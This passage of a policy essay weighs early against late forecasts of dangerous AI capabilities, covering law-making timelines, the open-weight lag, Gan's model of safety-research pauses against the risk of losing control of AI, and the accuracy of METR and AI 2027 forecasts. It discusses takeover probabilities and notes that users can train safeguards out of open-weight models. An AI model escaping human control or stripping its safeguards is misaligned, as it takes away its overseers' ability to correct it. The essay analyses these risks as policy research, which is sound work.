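For tornadoes, however, Anand reports a study by Simmons and Sutter (2008) suggesting that people who get a warning earlier are no less likely to be injured or killed than people who get one later. The study compares earlier warnings with later ones, so it does not mean that tornado warnings are useless.

One likely reason is that people need only a few minutes to get to a basement, so another ten minutes doesn't help once everyone who intends to shelter has had time to do so. Another possibility is that people with longer notice are less inclined to act. In laboratory studies that Anand cites, longer lead times had mixed effects, and hearing a warning too early could make the weather seem less dangerous. Extra notice is merely wasted if people have already taken shelter, but it does harm if it makes them complacent. We can't tell from the overall casualty figures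 which explanation is right.

People need very different amounts of time to act on a snow advisory. A commuter can cancel a trip in a minute, a head teacher needs an evening to close a school, and a road crew may need a day. More of them can act as the lead time grows, which may be why Anand found no decline in the benefit of additional notice.

Suppose a coastal city needs 36 hours to evacuate before a hurricane. A forecast 24 hours ahead is too late for a full evacuation, however accurate it is. According to the AEA, forecasters can now predict a hurricane's track 72 hours ahead more accurately than they could predict it 24 hours ahead forty years earlier. That progress would let the city evacuate fully for the first time.

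With 72 hours' notice, the city has more time than it needs, so improving accuracy becomes more valuable than adding notice. Evacuating the wrong stretch of coast is expensive and leaves people in danger where the storm hits. Anand cites two studies of hurricanes, by Martinez (2020) and by Molina and Rudik (2022), which found that the benefits of more accurate forecasts outweighed the cost of improving them. This is consistent with his own result for snow. Extra notice is worth more than extra accuracy only until there is enough time to carry out the most useful measure.

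People who plan disaster relief face this choice regularly. Some relief schemes pay out when a forecast passes an agreed threshold, before the flood or drought arrives. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) used a survey and interviews with experts in such schemes to identify confidence against lead time as one of three main trade-offs in designing them, along with accuracy against simplicity and adaptability against consistency.

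### Larger precautions, taken less often

*Forecast Improvements and Optimal Adaptation* (Anand, 2025), a theoretical paper, shows that more accurate forecasts lead to larger but less frequent precautions. For example, a council might have ice on ten nights in a hundred. If its forecasters can only pick out forty nights, each with a one-in-four chance of ice, the council sends out half its gritters on each of the forty. If the forecasters improve enough to name the ten icy nights exactly, it should send every gritter on those ten and none on the others.

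In this example the total amount of gritting falls by half. Anand found that better forecasts reduce the average precaution for people who are strongly averse to risk, but may increase it for those who are less averse. He also found that attitudes to risk matter less as forecasts improve. A later version, *Prediction Technologies and Optimal Loss Prevention*, describes the result as a convergence, in which cautious and bold people come to take similar precautions.

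For AI, this suggests that a coarse forecast justifies modest measures against several possible dangers, while a precise late estimate justifies a large response to one. It also suggests that some of the argument over early forecasts is about how much risk to accept, and would fade if a late test settled the facts. But a government can only make a large late response if it already has the means.

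### From weather to AI

Unlike a snowstorm, which passes within days, an AI capability remains once it arrives, so a protective measure that isn't ready by then can still be useful. The loss from starting late is the time spent without protection, which equals the response time minus the lead time, or zero if the lead time is longer.

Suppose a measure takes three years to put in place. A precise estimate one year before onset would leave the country unprotected for two years. Now suppose forecasters instead predict onset in five years, give or take two. If the government starts at once, the measure will be ready in three years, just in time for the earliest possible onset. At worst, onset comes after seven years, and the government will have maintained the measure for four years before needing it. The early forecast is better if two years of exposure would be worse than four years of maintenance.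 This comparison leaves out the chance that the capability never arrives. If the measure takes only six months, the government should wait for the precise estimate, which still leaves enough time.

This arithmetic assumes that harm builds up steadily over the unprotected years. If a single attack could do most of the damage, a measure two years late might come after that attack, and the case for starting early would be stronger.

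The reasoning about response time carries over to AI, but the measurements do not. Anand had 92,537 county-days with advisories to compare. A researcher studying whether earlier warnings of AI-enabled network attacks reduce harm would have only one onset for each level of the capability, and she might not know its date, whereas the start of snowfall is easy to observe.

Having few cases also makes it harder to tell whether the forecasters' method is sound. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish the uncertainty that forecasters can quantify from the possibility that their model is wrong. Someone who extends a trend in AI progress can state a range of dates, but the range is valid only if the trend continues, and the government will have to choose before she finds out whether it does. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as next year's test scores, occur more often and can give forecasters some of the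 practice they lack.

Two assumptions in Millner and Heyen's model fit AI poorly. The model assumes that conditions in each period are independent, so learning about one year reveals nothing about the next, but a capability that exists in one year will still exist in the following one. It also treats errors of the same size in either direction as equally harmful, whereas being unprepared for a dangerous capability may do far more harm than preparing for one that never comes. Policymakers planning adjustable measures can still apply the model's main lesson, which is to consider what the government will know later, but they should not use "one to four periods" as a rule for when to begin.

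Finally, the model's planner cannot change the conditions she prepares for. Millner and Heyen think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than it suits the whole world deciding how much to emit. Similarly, a small country with no large AI developers can treat the date of onset as largely outside its control. The United States and China cannot, because their own rules and spending may bring the date forward or push it back. If a warning persuades one of them to slow its developers down and the capability then does not appear by the forecast date, the forecasters will seem to have raised a false alarm, even though their warning may be the reason it did not appear.

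## Which responses stop being possible as the date approaches?

How early a forecast has to come depends on how long each measure takes to put in place. That time is easiest to work out for laws, because legislatures publish the date of every step.

### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, member states agreed a joint position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Negotiators reached a deal a year later. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, but companies had to comply with almost none of it at first. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the first bans applying from February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, though regulators could enforce those rules only from August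 2026.

Duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force less than a week before then postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Legislators wanted standards and support measures to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The duties are now due to start 79 months after they were proposed in April 2021. An expert who correctly forecast that month that a dangerous capability would arrive in five years would have given the EU too little notice to apply these rules in time.

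American states have moved faster. On 5 March 2025, New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers report on safety (encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). They passed it in June, and the governor signed it that December (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). A later amendment delayed enforcement until January 2027, 22 months after the bill was introduced. It also cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

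Illinois went further than New York by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* dates the bill to January 2025 and the governor's signature to 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit duty begins only in January 2028, to give developers time to build compliance programmes. The duty to have a safety framework starts on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The process from bill to audit duty will have taken 35 months. The starting date is the least certain part of that figure, since legislators can completely rewrite a bill without changing its number.

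In all three places, at least half of the wait comes after the law is made, so a parliament that worked twice as fast would shorten the total by at most a quarter. Governments can also shorten the wait after the law is made by drafting technical standards and training auditors before a law needs them. This costs little and might have prevented the EU's postponement.

Changing an existing law can be much quicker than making a new one. The Council took 17 months to get from its position on the original AI Act to final approval, but less than four months for the amendment. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026, seven months after negotiators agreed on it. A more disputed rule would probably take longer, since few politicians would defend such systems. Even so, a government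 that already has a general AI law can respond to a late estimate by amending it, an option that a government without such a law doesn't have.

### Measures that are harder to time

Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking who is buying. One company could install the software quickly, but a buyer it refuses can go to another supplier, so screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it. Getting them to do so probably requires a law, which would take two or three years judging by New York and Illinois, and the cooperation of other countries where suppliers operate.

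To harden its infrastructure, an electricity company can install an urgent software fix within days, but replacing old control equipment may take years. Even a fix installed within days may now come too late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

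*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that new international treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even AI far more capable than people might not speed this up dramatically. Once made, agreements can last a long time. Countries have left the Outer Space Treaty effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Countries that sign an agreement on AI also need ways to check that the others are keeping it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, cites work suggesting that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training a model from running it for customers. It is harder to tell research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. Inspectors could therefore probably verify a halt to training sooner than a promise to move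 computers from one kind of research to the other.

| Measure | Time taken or needed | Can it be reversed? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | Yes, by amendment | Council of the EU |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, from proposal | 79 months on current dates | Yes; already postponed by 16 months | European Commission, National Law Review |
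| EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual abuse material, from political deal | 7 months | Yes, by amendment | Council of the EU |
| New York's RAISE Act, from bill to enforcement | 22 months | Yes; penalties already cut | Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois audits, from bill to first duty | 35 months | Yes, by amendment | Digital Policy Alert, Skadden |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Perhaps 2–3 years, plus agreement abroad | Yes | Rough judgement from the state laws |
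| Hardening infrastructure | Days for urgent software fixes, perhaps years for equipment | The money is spent | Rough judgement |
| International agreement | Years | With difficulty | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| Tools to verify an agreement | No firm figure; checks on training are probably nearer than checks on safety research | Yes | Rough judgement from Gan |

### How long access controls help

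Access controls, such as a developer's filters and identity checks, are among the fastest measures to put in place, but they stop working against a capability once someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can train the safeguards out of them, as Leicht notes in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI.

The open-weight lag therefore limits how long access controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. By late November 2026 it had published no newer figure for general capability, although it put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

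Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the general lag could be nearly eight months.

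Suppose that hospitals need 24 months to prepare for a capability, and that access controls hold until open-weight models catch up with the first closed model that has it. If catching up takes four months, the hospitals must start 20 months before the closed model is released. If it takes eight, they must start 16 months before, so they need an early forecast either way. A software company that needs six months to fix its products could wait for the release if the lag is eight months, but would be two months late if the lag is four.

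These estimates measure the lag between one public release and another. If a developer keeps a model inside its laboratory for several months and tells everyone else about it, they have more time. The lag is also an average over general skills, so a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower.

Governments may be able to lengthen the lag. Leicht expects them to try, and thinks a state that controls chips and the most advanced AI could monitor other developers and slow the spread of powerful models. He worries about how much power this would concentrate. One country would also find it hard to do alone. In Epoch's data from May, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped its release.

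### Opportunities that close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities close before very powerful AI can help. Many people who expect such AI think that most problems can wait for it, because if developers succeed in making a system that is much more capable than people and does what they intend, it could solve the remaining problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new medicines by hand, for example, achieves little if AI will soon do it much faster.

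One reason to act early is that people follow precedents. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. Another reason is that people and institutions limit how fast some processes can go. Politicians serve terms of several years, and officials need time to learn a subject. During the covid-19 pandemic, a key meeting of the US medicines regulator on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, a period that faster science would not have shortened.

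MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an agreement that depends on neither side knowing who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign.

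A government normally waits so that it can learn something useful, but here what it learns removes the option. Insurance works the same way, since nobody can buy fire cover at a reasonable price once everyone knows whose house is burning. A very accurate forecast of who would win the race could therefore do harm by making the likely winner unwilling to share. A rough forecast that a race is coming, with no clear favourite, would leave both countries with a reason to talk.

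The agreement would be hard to enforce, because a country with overwhelming power could break it as easily as it could have refused to sign it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that the deal is possible in principle. To be worth much, it would need to give the weaker side something the stronger side could not take back later, and negotiators would have to work out what that would be before the race was decided.

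### Why safety research needs a head start

Gan's model applies the comparison of response time with lead time to the safety of AI systems themselves. He considers the danger that people permanently lose control of AI. In the model, a regulator promises to hold the laboratories building AI to a risk ceiling, which is a maximum chance of catastrophe per month, and a deadline. The deadline requires every level of capability to arrive within 12 months of when it would have without regulation, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival overtake. The regulator has to make both promises before knowing how productive safety research is.

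The clock starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and stops when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. In the meantime, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard, or rate at which catastrophe strikes, is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

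Here h is the danger of running the current model, and k × speed is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69.

Running the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The ceiling for the whole industry is 0.0492 a month. Safety research must therefore reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. If laboratories put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months to meet the ceiling (the small difference from 5.8 × 2.9 is due to rounding). They have 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay.

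A laboratory that spends everything on safety makes no progress on capability and has less margin if research is less productive than assumed. At 57% of the assumed productivity, the minimum rises from 17.2 to 30 months. If productivity is lower still, no policy can meet both commitments, so the regulator would have to accept more danger or more delay.

### Learning first

Gan proposes a policy that comes close to this limit. For the first 12 months, the laboratory stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops new models at the original pace, one year behind schedule. Because computing power doubles every six months, capability research that would have taken half of the laboratory's computers takes only an eighth of them after a year's wait, and the laboratory can use the rest for safety.

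Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% figure assumes fully productive safety research and would be higher if the research were less productive, so the comparison slightly understates the policy's advantage.

Customers get no service until the final model is finished, 30 months after the start. They lose all the value they would have had over two years, or 13% of it over five years. Gan also calculates versions in which customers lose less because they get some service during the second stage.

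| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Five-year services lost | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Fails even at the assumed level | None | 75% at the assumed level |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of the assumed level | 13% | 8% at that minimum, 2% at the assumed level |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5% for safety | 108% | 4.7% | 9% at the assumed level |
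| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 100% | 4.1% | 8% at the assumed level |

A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level could therefore reduce the loss from 13% of five-year services to 4.1%. As in the grid example, information has value, but here the value comes from learning how well a remedy works. Knowing the date of onset more precisely would not help the regulator choose between these policies.

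These numbers are judgements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay. It also judged that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40%, and Gan used that figure to calculate the productivity of safety research. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan notes that other estimates of the overall risk are much lower. One group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%.

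Gan's productivity limits stay the same at a lower starting risk because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stays at 0.0492 and safety research is as productive as before, a full-speed risk of 25% gives a minimum of about 10.5 months instead of 17.2. With a risk of 5%, laboratories need only about one halving, which takes just over three months. So anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller has far less reason to begin early, unless they also want a stricter ceiling.

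The model supports a more general conclusion that depends less on these numbers. A month of delay is worth

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from running the current model for another month. At the start, A is large and w is tiny. Towards the end, most of the danger that new knowledge could have prevented has passed, while the current model has become dangerous in itself. With safety research at its usual share, a month's delay becomes harmful just before month 16. In this scenario the laboratory passes through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, so a regulator who waits for clear signs of danger may find that pausing no longer helps.

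Delay is also useless without progress on safety. If safety research produced nothing, capping the computing power for capability research to stretch development to the full 30 months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because laboratories would run each dangerous model for longer.

### When waiting wins

Some options improve with time. A stronger model can help researchers find weaknesses in its successor, or help engineers repair software. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Research on 2026 models may also be irrelevant to 2029 models. If either is true, a government that concentrates its effort early may get less protection than one that waits.

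Gan gives an exact condition for this. He compares two pauses of the same length, one starting at an earlier date t₁ and the other at a later date t₂, with development following the same course afterwards. The later pause leaves less total hazard if

∫ from t₂ to T of λ(u) × [e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(u) × [1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + E₂ − E₁

T is the end of the period, and λ(u) is the hazard at date u if nobody pauses. The terms z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of useful knowledge that remain from the earlier and later pauses, and E₁ and E₂ are the dangers of running the current model during each. Waiting is better only if the extra protection that the later pause gives after t₂ (the left side) exceeds the protection that the laboratory gives up between the two dates plus any increase in danger during the pause itself (the right side).

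He tested this with 12-month pauses. When safety research stays equally productive and knowledge keeps its value, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. An immediate pause is still best if research becomes three times as productive over the period. If instead half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is two months in, but the benefit of waiting is negligible. A substantial wait is worthwhile only when both happen. The best time to start is then just after month nine, and the pause leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%.

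So in the case most favourable to waiting, starting early is only three percentage points worse. That is somewhat reassuring for a regulator who can't tell which case is true. But Gan tried only four combinations, and research might become ten times as productive, not three times. The condition would still apply, but the answer could be quite different.

A ceiling on the hazard can also rule out an early pause. Suppose the regulator allows a hazard of at most 0.15 a month in the case where research triples in productivity and half of the knowledge fades. A pause then works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. An earlier pause does not protect the final models well enough, because researchers learn slowly at first and much of what they learn is lost. By the end of the window, the hazard has reached the limit, so any later pause comes after the limit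 has been broken.

To order a pause within such a short window, a regulator would need a precise late estimate of the models' capabilities, the legal power to act at once, and a means of inspection. If setting up the power and the inspections took as long as the Illinois audits, work would have to begin more than a year before AI fully automates software engineering, which is when Gan's clock starts. The regulator would also have to know when that point came. Everyone can see it in the model, but real laboratories may reach it gradually and disagree about whether they have. A regulator who paused a year too soon could use up the whole 12-month lead over the rival before the months when delay was worth most.

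## How accurate have early forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Policymakers have to rely on a forecast when they start any measure that takes two or three years to put in place. AI forecasters mostly extend a measured trend, ask experts for dates, or model how AI progress might speed itself up. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that few of these forecasts are old enough to check. Most of those that can be checked concern programming tests and company revenues, so the accuracy of forecasts about dangerous capabilities has to be judged partly by analogy.

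### Extending a trend

AI tests are hard to use for tracking long trends because developers soon build systems that get nearly everything right, and testers then write a harder test with a different scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addressed this by using human working time as a common scale. Its researchers time skilled people on many tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a person a second to research problems that take eight hours. METR could then put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs.

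Over the whole series since GPT-2, the horizon doubled about every seven months. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January 2026, it found the same rate for the full period, but a doubling time of only 89 days for models released since 2024. In April, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The newest figure, from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026).

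To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster calculates

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Growing from one hour to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 7.3 doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach that target, a nearer one and a more distant one.

| Doubling time | From 1 hour to 4 hours (2 doublings) | From 1 hour to 160 hours (7.3 doublings) | From 1 hour to 2,000 hours (11 doublings) |
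|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 51 months | 77 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 29 months | 44 months |
| 89 days | 6 months | 21 months | 32 months |

The fastest and slowest rates give dates eight months apart for the nearest target, 30 months apart for a month-long task, and 45 months apart for a year-long task. An error in the doubling time is repeated with every doubling still to come, so the error in the forecast date is larger for more distant targets.

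An error in the present time horizon distorts a forecast less than an error in the growth rate, because it shifts every date by the same amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. It found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Measurement error of this kind therefore matters fairly little compared with changes in the growth rate, such as the one around 2024.

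A forecast based on the seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025 would have been too slow. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Two doublings over the next 14 months would have brought the best model to 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain because METR's tasks were by then nearly "saturated", in METR's word, but even the bottom of its range was 5 hours. On the old trend, a 12-hour horizon was not due until about May 2027, 15 months later.

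### The same trend, applied to real work

People who read METR's chart as a forecast of ordinary work have overestimated what AI can do. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The task lengths estimated from the METR trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

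Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be as much as ten times faster. But even divided by ten, the trend's figure is three or four times too high. Naam adds that OpenAI's own figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied, so the gap was widening.

METR's November tests offer a likely explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR gave models tasks that depend on judgement as well as the usual ones. The models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right and works best when a computer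 can check the answer. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not be general.

METR's own measurements have risen faster than the trend predicted, while AI's performance on office work has improved more slowly. Before using the trend, a government should ask whether the capability it fears is more like a programming test or more like choosing what to research next.

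### Asking experts

Surveys of AI researchers cover abilities that nobody can plot on a chart. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey, carried out in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. In the survey a year earlier, it was 2060. Neither date can be checked yet, but if the 2023 median is right, the 2022 median was 13 years too late.

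The researchers also forecast when labour would be fully automated, and their median date was 2116. This question differs from the first because firms would have to use the machines as well as own them. Even so, the 69-year gap between the two medians is hard to take seriously as a forecast of how long employers would leave such machines unused. Changing a question's wording while keeping the definition fixed can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so a survey date is of little use to a minister without the question that produced it.

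On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, the dates have moved even further. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast for general AI, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of work, went from about 50 years away to about five. Had the earlier forecast been right, it would have shortened only by the few years that had passed.

Surveys, Metaculus and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates. The argument that this strengthens the signal, because the methods are independent, is only partly convincing, since survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters read the same news and use the same chatbots. The shift also reflects badly on the forecasters. If an outsider can predict which way they will revise their dates next year, they should have made the revision already.

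On short-term questions that have been settled, experts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. A comparison published in September 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found that both experts and forecasters with proven records had underestimated progress, according to Teige. On the limited set of settled questions it had, the institute found no statistically significant link between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimate of the long-term risk of human extinction. A government therefore can't settle the argument about long-term danger by checking whose short-term forecasts were accurate.

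Forecasters have also overestimated AI capabilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, cite a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%. But the same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are still far apart. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, more than a decade before the survey's estimate of 2047, while some heads of AI companies expect it within four years. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of general AI. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely.

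### Building a scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about AI progress with specific dates and numbers. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and improve themselves until they far exceed human ability. Critics called it science fiction, but readers can check its predictions against events, which is an advantage over most writing about the future.

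In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions in AI 2027, a scenario they had co-written. They compared actual progress with each numerical prediction and found that, overall, it had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the figure was nearer 75%.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation didn't reach $500 billion until October, while the story's leading company reached that value in June. On METR's time horizons, the result depends on which forecast line is used. Progress almost exactly matched a typical run of the model behind the forecast, but was at 66% of the pace of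 the published line, which contained an error.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the results depended partly on how they chose to do it. They averaged across categories, which gave a lower figure than the 75% they would have got by averaging the individual predictions. They were more lenient with the story's descriptions, most of which they judged to be on schedule. For example, the story had advertisements for AI assistants that order a burrito, and they accepted OpenAI's animation of an assistant booking a trip as a match. That seems fair, but a critic could have graded it differently.

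If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Their own forecasts had also moved later. Kokotajlo has said that he and his coauthors already expected somewhat later dates than 2027 when they published the story. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), a Romanian report based on a Guardian story, quotes Malcolm Murray, an expert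 on AI risk, as saying that many other people had pushed their dates back over the past year.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models were better than he had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also admitted that their model has a serious weakness, which is that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

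### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Three months later, the group changed its forecast dates again. Researchers from METR had published a report on 5 November after spending 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

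In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That speed-up came five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted, although events had been lagging behind that scenario's other predictions. The forecasters study this question full-time, but they had badly misjudged the speed-up less than three months ahead. In August, even the boldest version of their model had put the chance of one this large by November at less than 4%.

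Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another prominent forecaster, had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks they should have. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, which he thinks the forecasters were wrong to discount.

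The group now forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They estimated the first date in several ways. In one, they ran their existing model many times with different assumptions, kept only the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and checked when the superhuman researcher arrived in those. The median was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, because the speed-up had grown too quickly in many of the runs they had kept. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's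 own figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. Using employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028.

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but many depend on data from a single company, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". METR itself warned that it had measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in its comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow.

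Analysts also disagree about the cause of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not. If the economists are right, the acceleration may last only as long as spending keeps rising, and the model's assumption that AI is already speeding up its own development would be too strong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% because, as the doubling table illustrates, a small change in the rate of acceleration greatly changes the date.

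In December 2025, the group behind the November forecast pushed back its date for automated coding by several years. Less than 12 months later, it was forecasting something more demanding for 2027. The group deserves credit for its willingness to revise, but these changes are a good reason for a minister not to build a plan around the latest year it has forecast, even though that forecast may well turn out to be right.

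### Whether and when

A government may want to know whether a capability is likely within the next few years, or which year it will arrive. Forecasters have done better on the first question, at least for skills they can measure.

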